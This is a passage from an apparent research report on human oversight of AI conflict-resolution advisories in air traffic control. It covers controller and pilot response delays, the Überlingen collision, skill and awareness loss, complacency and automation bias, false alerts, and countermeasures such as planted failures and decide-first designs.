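The 30 seconds for a slow pilot is a cautious assumption from ICAO's safety work rather than a measurement. The last column describes a rare case, because a slow controller and a slow pilot will seldom occur together.

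The typical case is probably a little optimistic for aircraft at cruising level, because Lutz and colleagues used traffic around Los Angeles airport. *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances* (2025), a study of roughly 830,000 Swedish clearances, found that pilots begin manoeuvres sooner below 10,000 feet than above 30,000. Krauth and colleagues put the average delay in the Swedish data at 20 to 21 seconds, and measured delays of 20 and 22 seconds for two turns in the upper airspace near Maastricht. However, a 10-degree turn takes only about 10 seconds after it begins, so small turns finish well before the average turn does.

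In the crossing of two airliners described at the start, the advisory appears eight minutes before the closest approach, so a delay of 35 seconds before the turn begins matters little. If it appeared two minutes before, the same delay would use up more than a quarter of the time. An aircraft at 480 knots that turns 30 degrees moves about 4 nautical miles sideways each minute, so every 15 seconds of delay reduces the sideways distance it can cover by about 1 nautical mile.

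The AWARE prototype checks its manoeuvres for delays of up to 30 seconds, but by this budget the aircraft would typically begin to turn after 35 seconds. A controller who took an ordinary amount of time to read the advice could therefore issue a manoeuvre that the software had not checked for a start that late. The designers could add a check at 45 or 60 seconds, but fewer manoeuvres would pass it.

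All of this time is needed just to agree with the advice. A controller who rejects it also has to find another manoeuvre. If that takes 20 more seconds and the conflict is two minutes away, the aircraft has 65 seconds to move aside instead of 85. With a 30-degree turn, it will end up 4.3 miles off its old path instead of 5.7. The controller's own plan has to be good enough to make up for that loss, so it can be reasonable for controllers to accept advice they would have rejected with more time.

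Chen and colleagues in Singapore built these delays into their software. In their simulation, one controller manages a square sector 100 nautical miles across. For each rerouted aircraft, the controller makes one decision and speaks to the pilot twice, first to turn the aircraft away and later to send it back towards its exit point. The controller can do only one thing at a time. To allow for slow responses, the software reserves 2.76 seconds for the decision and 17.74 seconds for each radio exchange, or about 38 seconds per aircraft.

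At 160 flights an hour, the success rate was up to 24.3% lower than for software that ignored the time a controller needs. At 60 flights an hour, which the researchers describe as twice the highest density seen in practice, the software still resolved every conflict. So at ordinary densities, the time a controller needs need not prevent such a tool from working. But the study used a simulated controller, who needed no more time in heavy traffic than in light traffic, and the model set aside no time for working out an alternative. The study shows that a controller may have time to approve the advice, but the argument from final say also requires time to override it.

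A veto also has to leave people enough time to respond. If software sent each instruction 15 seconds after displaying it unless the controller vetoed it, many of the controllers in the FAA's tests would not have been ready to speak by then. Pressing a veto button is quicker than composing an instruction, but the person still has to notice the advice and understand it first.

### Überlingen

The 2002 collision over Überlingen is the best-known case of a controller and a machine giving opposite instructions. The machine was the collision-avoidance equipment on both aircraft, which used fixed rules rather than AI and worked as designed that night. The case is relevant here because the controller had authority over the traffic but lacked nearly everything needed to use that authority well.

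*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes how a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, using another frequency and another workstation. His colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights, and managers had tolerated this practice for years.

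| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alert in Karlsruhe warns a German controller, who then cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
| 21:34:42 | The equipment on both aircraft warns the crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The equipment orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin a descent |
| 21:35:00 | A conflict alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
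| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out the equipment's instruction to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent again, but none of the crew mentioned that the equipment's instruction should take priority.

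The controller did not see the problem until 43 seconds before the collision. Technicians' work on the radar system had switched off the visual conflict alert, and his screen did not show that it was off. The BFU later recommended that systems show when such alerts are unavailable and that the audible warning continue until the controller acknowledges it.

He also had little independent information. His flight strips, which list each aircraft's route and level, revealed the conflict only when read together with the radar display. A separate system in Karlsruhe detected the conflict more than two minutes before the collision, but the controller there could not phone Zurich because its main telephone system was out of service for the same work and the backup had a fault. When the Zurich controller repeated his instruction, he did not know that he was overriding the Tupolev's equipment, which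 had ordered a climb but had no automatic way to send him that order.

The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction instead of the equipment's. It also found underlying causes: the company's management had failed to keep the workstations staffed at night, and the international rules on collision avoidance were incomplete and partly contradictory.

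Days after the accident, officials still disagreed about what those rules required. According to DW's *Contradictions in flight rules put passengers at risk*, European officials insisted that pilots had to follow the equipment, while Russian officials said their pilots should consider both instructions and decide for themselves. On 1 October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow the equipment regardless of a controller's instructions, unless doing so would be too dangerous. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Eurocontrol allows exceptions only for dangers as basic as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

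The new rule took a decision away from pilots, who had no time to make it well. They still fly the manoeuvre, so the system is formally advisory, but they have lost most of their freedom to reject its advice. This is because the two aircraft avoid each other by making opposite manoeuvres, and a crew that follows its own judgement can prevent that from working.

The rule should not extend to AI advisories for separation. A controller minutes from a conflict usually has more time and may know things the software does not, and collision-avoidance equipment has a far narrower task. But an agency that adopts such advisories should decide beforehand whose instruction prevails when two of them disagree, because the crew at Überlingen had to work that out in 36 seconds. Such a disagreement could arise, for instance, when the software in neighbouring sectors recommends incompatible turns for the same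 pair of aircraft.

### Whether the person could do better

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the main difficulty in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. They also expect operators to take over when the automation fails, although it has removed the daily practice that would keep operators ready.

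The AWARE prototype has this structure, since it leaves the controller to solve any conflict for which it finds no safe manoeuvre. A controller who used it for years would mostly solve conflicts that the software could not, and would get less and less practice on simpler ones.

Besides practice, a controller needs situation awareness to take over, which means knowing where the aircraft are, what they are doing and what they will do next. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how situation awareness changes when an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, takes over decisions in a navigation task. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss largely to the change from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's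 solution.

In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman studied how air traffic controllers would perform under Free Flight, a proposal at the time to make pilots responsible for separation and leave controllers to monitor them. Eighteen controllers worked in a simulation, sometimes controlling the traffic and sometimes only watching it, with moderate or heavy traffic. They were worse at detecting conflicts when they only watched, and also when traffic was heavy. The researchers recommended that controllers keep the authority for separation.

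*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) reports an FAA experiment in which controllers worked four half-hour scenarios in an invented sector, again either controlling or monitoring the traffic. The experiment measured situation awareness by how quickly controllers could answer questions about the traffic. Heavier traffic made no difference to this measure while they were controlling, but caused a sharp decline while they were monitoring. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions correctly after monitoring than after controlling.

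The controllers did not notice the difference. They found monitoring less work and thought their awareness was as good as before. An agency therefore has to test whether its controllers are ready to take over rather than rely on their own assessment. It can, for instance, interrupt a simulation and ask where a particular aircraft will be in three minutes.

In both simulations the monitoring controllers played no active part in directing traffic, so the results probably overstate the loss for a controller who receives advisories but still speaks to every aircraft. They apply more closely to a controller who can only veto the software's decisions. A controller who must approve each instruction falls somewhere in between, depending on details such as how the instructions are sent. If the software sends them by text, the controller no longer says them aloud or hears the pilot repeat them, and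 may remember less of what the aircraft are doing.

Skills fade over months, but awareness can be lost within half an hour. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to remain qualified, according to Procter and Rouncefield. They cite several studies that warn of skill loss if controllers become supervisors of software, but these studies don't measure it. Data on how fast a controller's ability to resolve conflicts declines are hard to find.

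The 14-hour minimum may also ensure less practice once a recommender is in use. Suppose a sector produces six conflicts an hour. In 14 hours, a controller working alone would solve 84, while one who accepted the software's solution for nine out of ten would solve only about eight. Both would satisfy the rule, so a regulator might do better to count the conflicts a controller has solved without help.

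### Rotation, practice and adaptive allocation

Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating controllers between supervising software and controlling traffic themselves, along with continued hands-on work and training in what the software can and cannot do. Rotation should preserve skill, but it does little for awareness, because a controller who worked by hand yesterday still won't know why the software turned an aircraft five minutes ago. It also requires staff, and agencies want the software partly because they are short of controllers.

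Controllers also need to practise without the tool. The simplest way is to switch it off in quiet hours, but that gives them practice only with easy traffic. A simulator can supply the hard cases. After Überlingen, the BFU recommended that Swiss controllers train regularly, including in simulators, to recognise conflicts and to restore separation quickly after losing it. For controllers who use a recommender, some exercises should begin with a conflict already developing and several of the software's earlier instructions still in effect, because starting with a fresh sector doesn't prepare them to take over partway through.

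Designers can also keep the person more involved from the start. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to do this, instead of giving each task entirely to the person or the machine. With a conflict tool, the controller might propose the manoeuvre and the software might check it, which is how British en route controllers already use their tool.

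Adaptive allocation goes further by changing the division of work during the shift. In CODA, the mode depends on current and predicted near-term traffic, task load and controller condition. CODA researchers are studying whether brain activity, heart rhythm, eye movements and skin conductance can show that a controller is tired or overloaded. The assistant could then take over some tasks before a busy period and hand them back afterwards.

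Controllers need the most help when traffic is heavy, but Willems and Truitt found that this is also when monitoring harms their awareness most. Software that took over separation whenever traffic built up would therefore turn the controller into a monitor at the worst possible time. Veyrié and colleagues avoid this by limiting the CODA assistant to non-critical tasks that help traffic flow smoothly. The controller keeps separation and conflict resolution in every mode, and can interrupt or reverse what CODA is doing. As a result, CODA cannot relieve the controller of the most demanding part of the work.

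The switching can become a burden, because controllers would find it hard to keep track of which tasks belong to the assistant if the system reassigned them every few minutes. The system might also mistake a calm expert for a drowsy one and take away work that was keeping the expert alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm overall performance if it only turns the operator's load into more diffuse forms, and that designers can push adaptive automation too far. Veyrié and colleagues developed CODA's rules in workshops with expert controllers, a sensible way to learn what controllers would accept. Their paper covers the design but does not measure whether controllers perform better with CODA. A useful test would make the assistant fail in heavy traffic and compare its users' recovery time with that of controllers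 who had been working without it.

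## Why wrong advice goes unnoticed

A controller may see a bad advisory in time, have the information to judge it, and still approve it without checking. Researchers mainly attribute this to complacency and automation bias. Experiments since the 1990s have produced both effects in students and in working controllers. Their size in a real control room is harder to estimate, partly because someone who only occasionally checks reliable software may be using their time sensibly rather than being complacent.

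### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking automation less often than its error rate and the severity of its errors warrant. It describes how someone monitors, so a controller can be complacent for months without anything going wrong. Automation bias occurs in particular decisions, when someone has contrary evidence available but still follows wrong automated advice, or fails to act because the automation gave no prompt.

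*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies these ideas to language models that use security software, distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. Suppose an air traffic controller's software recommends a climb to 36,000 feet, but the radar screen shows another aircraft crossing at that level. A controller who issues the climb makes an error of commission. A controller who leaves two converging aircraft alone because the software failed to flag them makes an error of omission.

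Complacency often leads to automation bias, since a controller who does not look at the radar screen will not see evidence that the software's advice is wrong. But a controller can also see a conflicting aircraft on the screen and assume the software has allowed for it.

A missed error alone does not prove either. Suppose a controller approves a recommended turn that takes an aircraft into the path of a third one. At least five explanations are possible, and they differ in what the controller did and in what would probably have happened without the software.

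| Explanation | What the controller did | The same traffic without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Checked as often as the software's record warranted, but not this time | Would probably have seen the third aircraft |
| Complacency | Had checked too seldom throughout the shift | Would probably have seen it |
| Automation bias | Had the third aircraft in plain view and followed the advice anyway | Would probably have chosen another turn |
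| Fatigue | Was missing all sorts of things, including radio calls | Would probably have missed it too |
| Ordinary error | Checked, but misjudged the third aircraft's speed | Could easily have made the same mistake |

Wrong advice can go unnoticed for several reasons at once. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, lists fatigue, monotony, a disrupted body clock and high mental load as causes of lapses in attention, and notes that controllers may also respond more slowly when automation handles routine tasks. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real one is more complicated. How someone uses a computer's help depends on the details of the case, the person's skill and the design of the software.

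### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A controller with a dozen aircraft on the frequency has to answer pilots, coordinate with the next sector and judge the software's advisories. A pilot who gets no answer will call again, but an unchecked advisory nearly always turns out to be fine, so experience encourages the controller to give the software less attention.

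Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. These findings are unsurprising if attention is the cause. An expert can judge an aircraft's path better than a novice can, but only after looking at it. Practice with a reliable tool mostly shows controllers more cases where the tool is right, and telling them to check every advisory does not give them more time to do so.

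The classic demonstration of complacency is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation steered, managed fuel and monitored engine gauges at the same time. Automation was supposed to detect and correct engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch those it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and alternated between the two for others.

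After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability detected roughly a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected roughly four fifths. When the researchers removed the other two tasks, people detected failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or variable, so the failures themselves were not hard to see.

The automation in the study was too unreliable for any agency to put into service. Even the better version missed one fault in eight, so the volunteers had plenty of evidence that it could fail. A controller whose software gives one unsafe advisory in 1,000 has far less reason to stay alert.

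### Controllers whose conflict aid failed

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, with pilots responsible for separation. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. An agency that tested only the reliable aid would have seen its benefits but not this problem.

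Rovira and Parasuraman studied a similar aid in 2010 with 12 fully qualified controllers, who worked four half-hour scenarios. Some of the aircraft were free to choose their own paths, and the controllers were responsible for the rest. The controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately with a reliable aid than without one. Detection fell to 25% with an aid that missed conflicts and to 50% with one that gave false alarms. The difference between the two kinds of failure is uncertain because the study had only 12 controllers. The conference version, *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), called it a marginal trend.

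The controllers seem to have realised that the unreliable aid was poor. They felt more confident about working without automation when the aid was imperfect than when it was reliable. Recognising this did not restore their performance, which suggests that an agency cannot rely on controllers' doubts about a tool to catch its mistakes.

Both experiments compared one aid with no aid. In her research on situation awareness, Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. According to General Aviation News (2009), people with more automation were less able to detect impending collisions when the automation failed.

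### More automation, worse recovery

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind, including those by Sethumadhavan and by Metzger and Parasuraman. They counted automation as greater if it took over a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or did more of the work within the same stage. They measured its effects by rank correlation, where 1 would mean that performance always rose with more automation and −1 that it always fell.

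In a set of 18 experiments, more automation usually improved performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation of 0.51 between the degree of automation and performance. When the automation failed and people had to take over, the average correlation was −0.34, so more automation usually made performance worse. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The harm to performance was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, as it does when a recommender replaces an alert. However, only nine of the experiments measured how well people took over, and most of the 18 used students as participants.

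Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics of the levels-of-automation scheme, accept that the criteria for choosing the 18 studies were reasonable. But they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so a control room differs from a laboratory task in more than the number of aircraft. They prefer to study real work and derive design principles from it.

Two recent experiments from the University of Western Australia suggest that the details of automation matter as much as the amount. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated traffic, with a median of eight aircraft in the sector. For half of them, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same level, and the student decided whether they would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved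 conflicts by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

When the software missed a conflict, students with automatic resolution took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than students without it. That delay is almost as long as controllers in the FAA's earlier tests typically took to respond to an alert. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

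Every three minutes, the researchers also asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict, which fits the attentional explanation. For each point that trust rose above their average, students were 1.36 times more likely to resolve one, though many people would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that these students had become better at predicting what the software would do. In an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust had made students slower, so trust ratings are a poor basis for deciding who needs watching.

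Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, used similar software but made it fail only once for each of 192 participants. When automatic resolution failed but highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had automatic resolution alone. But when participants had only highlighting and it failed, the share who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than among those who had automatic resolution alone.

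This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that less automation is safer. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the highlighting to guide their attention. A person shown marked pairs has a reason to search only those pairs. Six failures in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues may have taught the students to look elsewhere too, but Bowden's participants had no such warning. A conflict tool benefits from a second display that keeps working when the advisory fails, but if the same forecast drives both, a forecast error will make both fail.

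### Newer evidence on AI advice

Experiments that test AI advisories with working controllers remain small. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a European trial with eight licensed controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. Over three days, they separated traffic using a conflict detection tool, with and without advisories from AI trained on real controllers' decisions. A comparison like this can show whether advisories save time or effort. To measure complacency, the researchers would also need to include some wrong advisories and count how many the controllers accepted.

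*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a 2026 study at ENAC, France's civil aviation university, included automation malfunctions. Participants handled more than 15 aircraft at a time, with up to three simultaneous conflicts. They worked for eight minutes with high automation, including an automatic conflict solver, then eight minutes with ordinary tools, and finally eight minutes with high automation that malfunctioned. Any change in the last phase is difficult to interpret because participants had already worked in dense traffic for 16 minutes. They had also just worked manually, which may have made them more alert than a controller who had used the software all morning.

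Larger studies of people who aren't controllers find less automation bias than the experiments with controllers might suggest. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

These rates are not comparable with the 25% and 50% detection rates in Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment. The West Point study measured only errors of commission, while the experiments with conflict aids mostly measured omissions, in which the software failed to flag a conflict and the person didn't find it. A recommender can fail either way, but a missed conflict is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen, while a bad turn gives the controller a proposal to examine, which may look odd.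 Most of the laboratory evidence from air traffic concerns missed conflicts, so it may overstate how often controllers would accept a visibly bad advisory.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Controllers may be similarly reluctant to reject an advisory when they would then have to find another manoeuvre.

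### Real alerts and the "cry wolf" effect

Laboratory results do not always carry over to real control rooms. One prediction is that frequent false alarms cause a "cry wolf" effect, where people ignore true alerts or respond late. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, 2009) looked for this effect in records of 495 real conflict alerts. They used the aircraft's tracks to determine whether each alert was true and how the controller responded. The records came from five facilities, according to the conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009).

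Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58% across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or acted later. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

These controllers were searching for conflicts themselves and using the alert as a backup. The result is therefore good evidence that experienced controllers can cope with an imperfect alert. It is weaker evidence about recommenders, because a controller may gradually stop searching for conflicts first if a recommender finds them several minutes ahead and proposes solutions.

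The study also contains a hint of this. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system (assuming all was well while it was silent) but complied with it less (acting less often when it sounded). They therefore depended most on the system's silence when their own judgement was weakest.

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts in the United States were a nuisance. The estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it can include accurate alerts about problems that controllers had already solved. The worst systems perform much worse than this. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, a 2024 study, found that 313 of 315 alerts in one West African system were false. Controllers using such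 a system might see two true alerts in 11 months, so the absence of a cry wolf effect at a false alert rate of 45% is little reassurance about how they would respond.

### When it is rational not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the idea of complacency itself. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* reprints, they write that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously. The best strategy is to look most often at whatever changes fastest or matters most, and seldom at a system that hardly ever fails, so even a person who follows it perfectly will miss some failures.

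A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose one recommended route in 1,000 is bad, and a dispatcher can always spot it with a 10-second check. Catching one bad route then takes an average of 10,000 seconds of checking, or nearly three hours. If a bad route delays a driver by 40 minutes, checking every route takes more time than it saves. Preventing a loss of separation is certainly worth three hours of a controller's work, but during each check the controller is not watching the rest of the sector. If each check raises the chance of missing another, equally serious conflict by more than 1 in 1,000, checking every advisory makes the sector more dangerous.

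The objection leaves open that complacency happens, but it shows that researchers need a standard for how often people should check. *A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* works one out for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than the optimum, so their monitoring does seem to have been flawed in that case. Any such result depends on the penalties the modellers choose, and a different penalty for a missed fault could make the same behaviour count as sensible instead of complacent.

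A missed failure is not enough to demonstrate complacency. The experiment also needs a comparison group that handles the same traffic without the software. If 50% of controllers miss a conflict with the software and 45% miss it without, the software accounts for few of the misses. Researchers also have to record what people checked before the failure, using eye movements or the information they opened, and compare this with the checking that the software's error rate, the stakes and the other tasks justified. To demonstrate automation bias, they have to confirm that evidence against the advice was available when the person decided. A controller who follows advice because they could not have known about a restriction in the next sector is not showing bias.

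Tests of human oversight should also count how often people reject good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. A controller who rejected every advisory would catch every unsafe one but make the software useless.

By this standard, there is strong evidence that automation can make people miss its failures, but weaker evidence that they are checking too little. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did better without the aid, so the conflict was not simply too hard to see. Griffiths and colleagues compared two kinds of automation, so their results cannot show how much better or worse the students would have done with none.

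### What happens when the software improves

If people check reliable software less often, some of the benefit of making it more reliable will be lost. The loss grows as they catch a smaller share of its errors.

Suppose a recommender issues 1,000 advisories a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, and controllers catch 70% of the unsafe ones. On average, they miss 0.3 unsafe advisories a day, or about 110 a year. The developer then makes the software ten times more reliable, which reduces unsafe advisories to 0.1 a day. Controllers check less, and their catch rate falls to 40%, so they miss 0.06 a day, or about 22 a year. The number of missed unsafe advisories falls only fivefold, although the software improved tenfold.

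To find the catch rate *c* at which the gain would vanish, set the new number equal to the old one:

0.1 × (1 − *c*) = 0.3

This gives *c* = −2, or a catch rate of minus 200%, which is impossible. Even if controllers caught nothing, only 0.1 unsafe advisories a day would pass, a third of the original number. In this example, complacency can therefore reduce the gain from tenfold to threefold but cannot eliminate it.

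A smaller improvement in reliability is more easily lost. If the software becomes *k* times more reliable, the gain disappears when the catch rate falls to 1 − 0.3*k*, which is 40% for software that is twice as reliable.

| Software | Unsafe advisories a day | Share caught | Unsafe advisories that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 70% | 0.3 |
| Twice as reliable | 0.5 | 40% | 0.3 |
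| Ten times as reliable | 0.1 | 40% | 0.06 |
| Ten times as reliable, with no checking | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 |

The result also depends on how good the controllers were to begin with, and complacency does the most harm where oversight was most effective. If controllers originally caught 95% of unsafe advisories, 0.05 a day would get past them. If the software then improved tenfold, a fall in the catch rate to 50% would cancel the gain, and a lower rate would let through more unsafe advisories than before.

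The calculation holds only if the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the earlier ones. They may be subtler, because developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, and the catch rate could then fall even if controllers checked as diligently as before. The number of advisories may also grow if the agency responds to better software by giving each controller more traffic. If the number triples, 0.18 unsafe advisories will pass each day instead of 0.06.

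The errors also become too rare to learn from. If 50 controllers share the 1,000 advisories, each sees an unsafe one about every 50 working days with the original software, and about every 500 working days, or more than two years, with the improved version. Many controllers would then have no experience of unsafe advisories when they meet one, like the participants in Bowden and colleagues' study whose software failed only once.

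### Countermeasures

Showing people failures on purpose can help counter this. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate complacency. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people also noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied. An agency can plant failures in simulator sessions, but it should not make its actual software less reliable.

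Planting wrong advisories during live work is harder. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons into pictures of real bags and identify them to the screener afterwards. A recommender could do the same if it sends instructions to the cockpit by text, because it could block a planted advisory when the controller clicked "accept". If the controller speaks to the pilot directly, the software cannot stop a dangerous instruction. One planted advisory per controller every five working days would be a hundred times as frequent as the real errors in the improved software above, and would let the agency measure the catch rate directly. But for safety the agency might plant them only in quiet traffic, when controllers have the most time to check, and the measured rate would then overstate how many errors controllers catch in a busy sector.

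Another method is to occasionally return the task to the person. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit as well understood from experiments and presents a computer model that reproduces it. Like rotation between manual and supervised work, this method requires traffic that a controller can safely handle without help.

Designers can also display the software's uncertainty, so that people know which advisories most need checking. Suppose the original software marks 100 of its 1,000 daily advisories as doubtful, and these contain 80% of the unsafe ones. A marked advisory is then 36 times as likely to be unsafe as an unmarked one. If controllers catch 90% of the marked unsafe advisories and 20% of the unmarked ones, 0.24 unsafe advisories a day will pass, compared with 0.3 without marks. If the marks cover only half of the unsafe advisories,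 0.45 will pass, more than without marks.

Displaying uncertainty therefore helps only if the software shows high uncertainty when its advice is wrong. It will often not do so when it lacks a fact, such as an unwritten rule about spacing in the next sector, because nothing in its data indicates a problem. The experimental evidence is limited. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied student pilots using a conflict alert and called for more research on alerts that display how likely a conflict is. The errors Bowden's participants made when the highlighting failed are a reason for caution, because an advisory not marked as uncertain may get as little attention as an unmarked pair of aircraft.

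The evidence is better for asking people to decide before they see the advice. This is a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. In one of the main experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, the designs that reduced over-reliance the most were the ones participants liked least. The participants were members of the public doing a simple task with no other duties, so the size of the benefit for controllers is uncertain.

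The main drawback of having controllers solve each conflict before seeing the software's solution is time. The software saves them no effort on finding a solution, and two minutes before a loss of separation they may not have time to find their own and then review the software's. A traffic manager planning reroutes three hours ahead could easily work this way, as could a dispatcher before the vans leave. They might do so for one recommendation in twenty, chosen at random, to stay in practice and measure how often they agree with the software.

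Accountability can also reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong the bias is and how long it lasts.

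Controllers already answer for separation, so an agency probably has less to gain from added accountability than the experiment suggests. It may gain more with traffic managers if it is unclear whether the specialist who passes on a reroute or the manager who accepts it is responsible for checking it. Accountability also doesn't give a busy person time to check. If an agency punishes controllers for missing errors they had no realistic chance of catching, they may stop reporting such errors. They may also protect themselves by rejecting more advice, including correct advice.

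## Why controllers reject good advice, and whether explanations help

Controllers reject a good deal of advice that would have worked. In the best-known experiment, they rejected about a third of the advice, including a quarter of the solutions that were, unknown to them, their own. Developers have tried to address this by making the advice resemble what the controller would have done and by showing the reasons for it. Resemblance has often raised acceptance, but explanations mostly have not. Higher acceptance is useful only if controllers still reject wrong advice, and the main experiments included no advice designed to be wrong.

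### Acceptance and correct reliance

*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* says a controller might reject software's advice because they don't understand what the software is doing or because they prefer another solution.

Conformance is the degree to which a recommendation matches the way the person would have solved the problem. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, distinguishes a match in the solution from a match in the reasoning behind it. For example, software may recommend turning an aircraft right to save fuel, while the controller would make the same turn to avoid a storm. The controller sees only the recommended turn and tends to infer the software's reasoning from it.

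*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) defines transparency as revealing a system's internal processes, and explainability as making its processes and results understandable. (ATCOs are air traffic control officers.) Displaying a neural network's whole algorithm would make a tool transparent but explain nothing to a controller. The message "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" would explain a tool's alert without revealing how the tool works.

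Most experiments measure acceptance, the share of advisories that controllers take. Agencies need correct reliance, which means taking the sound advisories and rejecting the unsafe ones. Suppose 5 of 100 advisories are unsafe. A controller who accepts all 100 has an acceptance rate of 100%, but has accepted all 5 unsafe ones. A colleague who rejects those 5, along with 19 sound ones, has an acceptance rate of 76%. The first controller even makes more correct decisions, 95 compared with 81. This is another reason to count the two kinds of error separately, because a needless rejection usually creates some extra work, while an unsafe acceptance can lead to a loss of separation.

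### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

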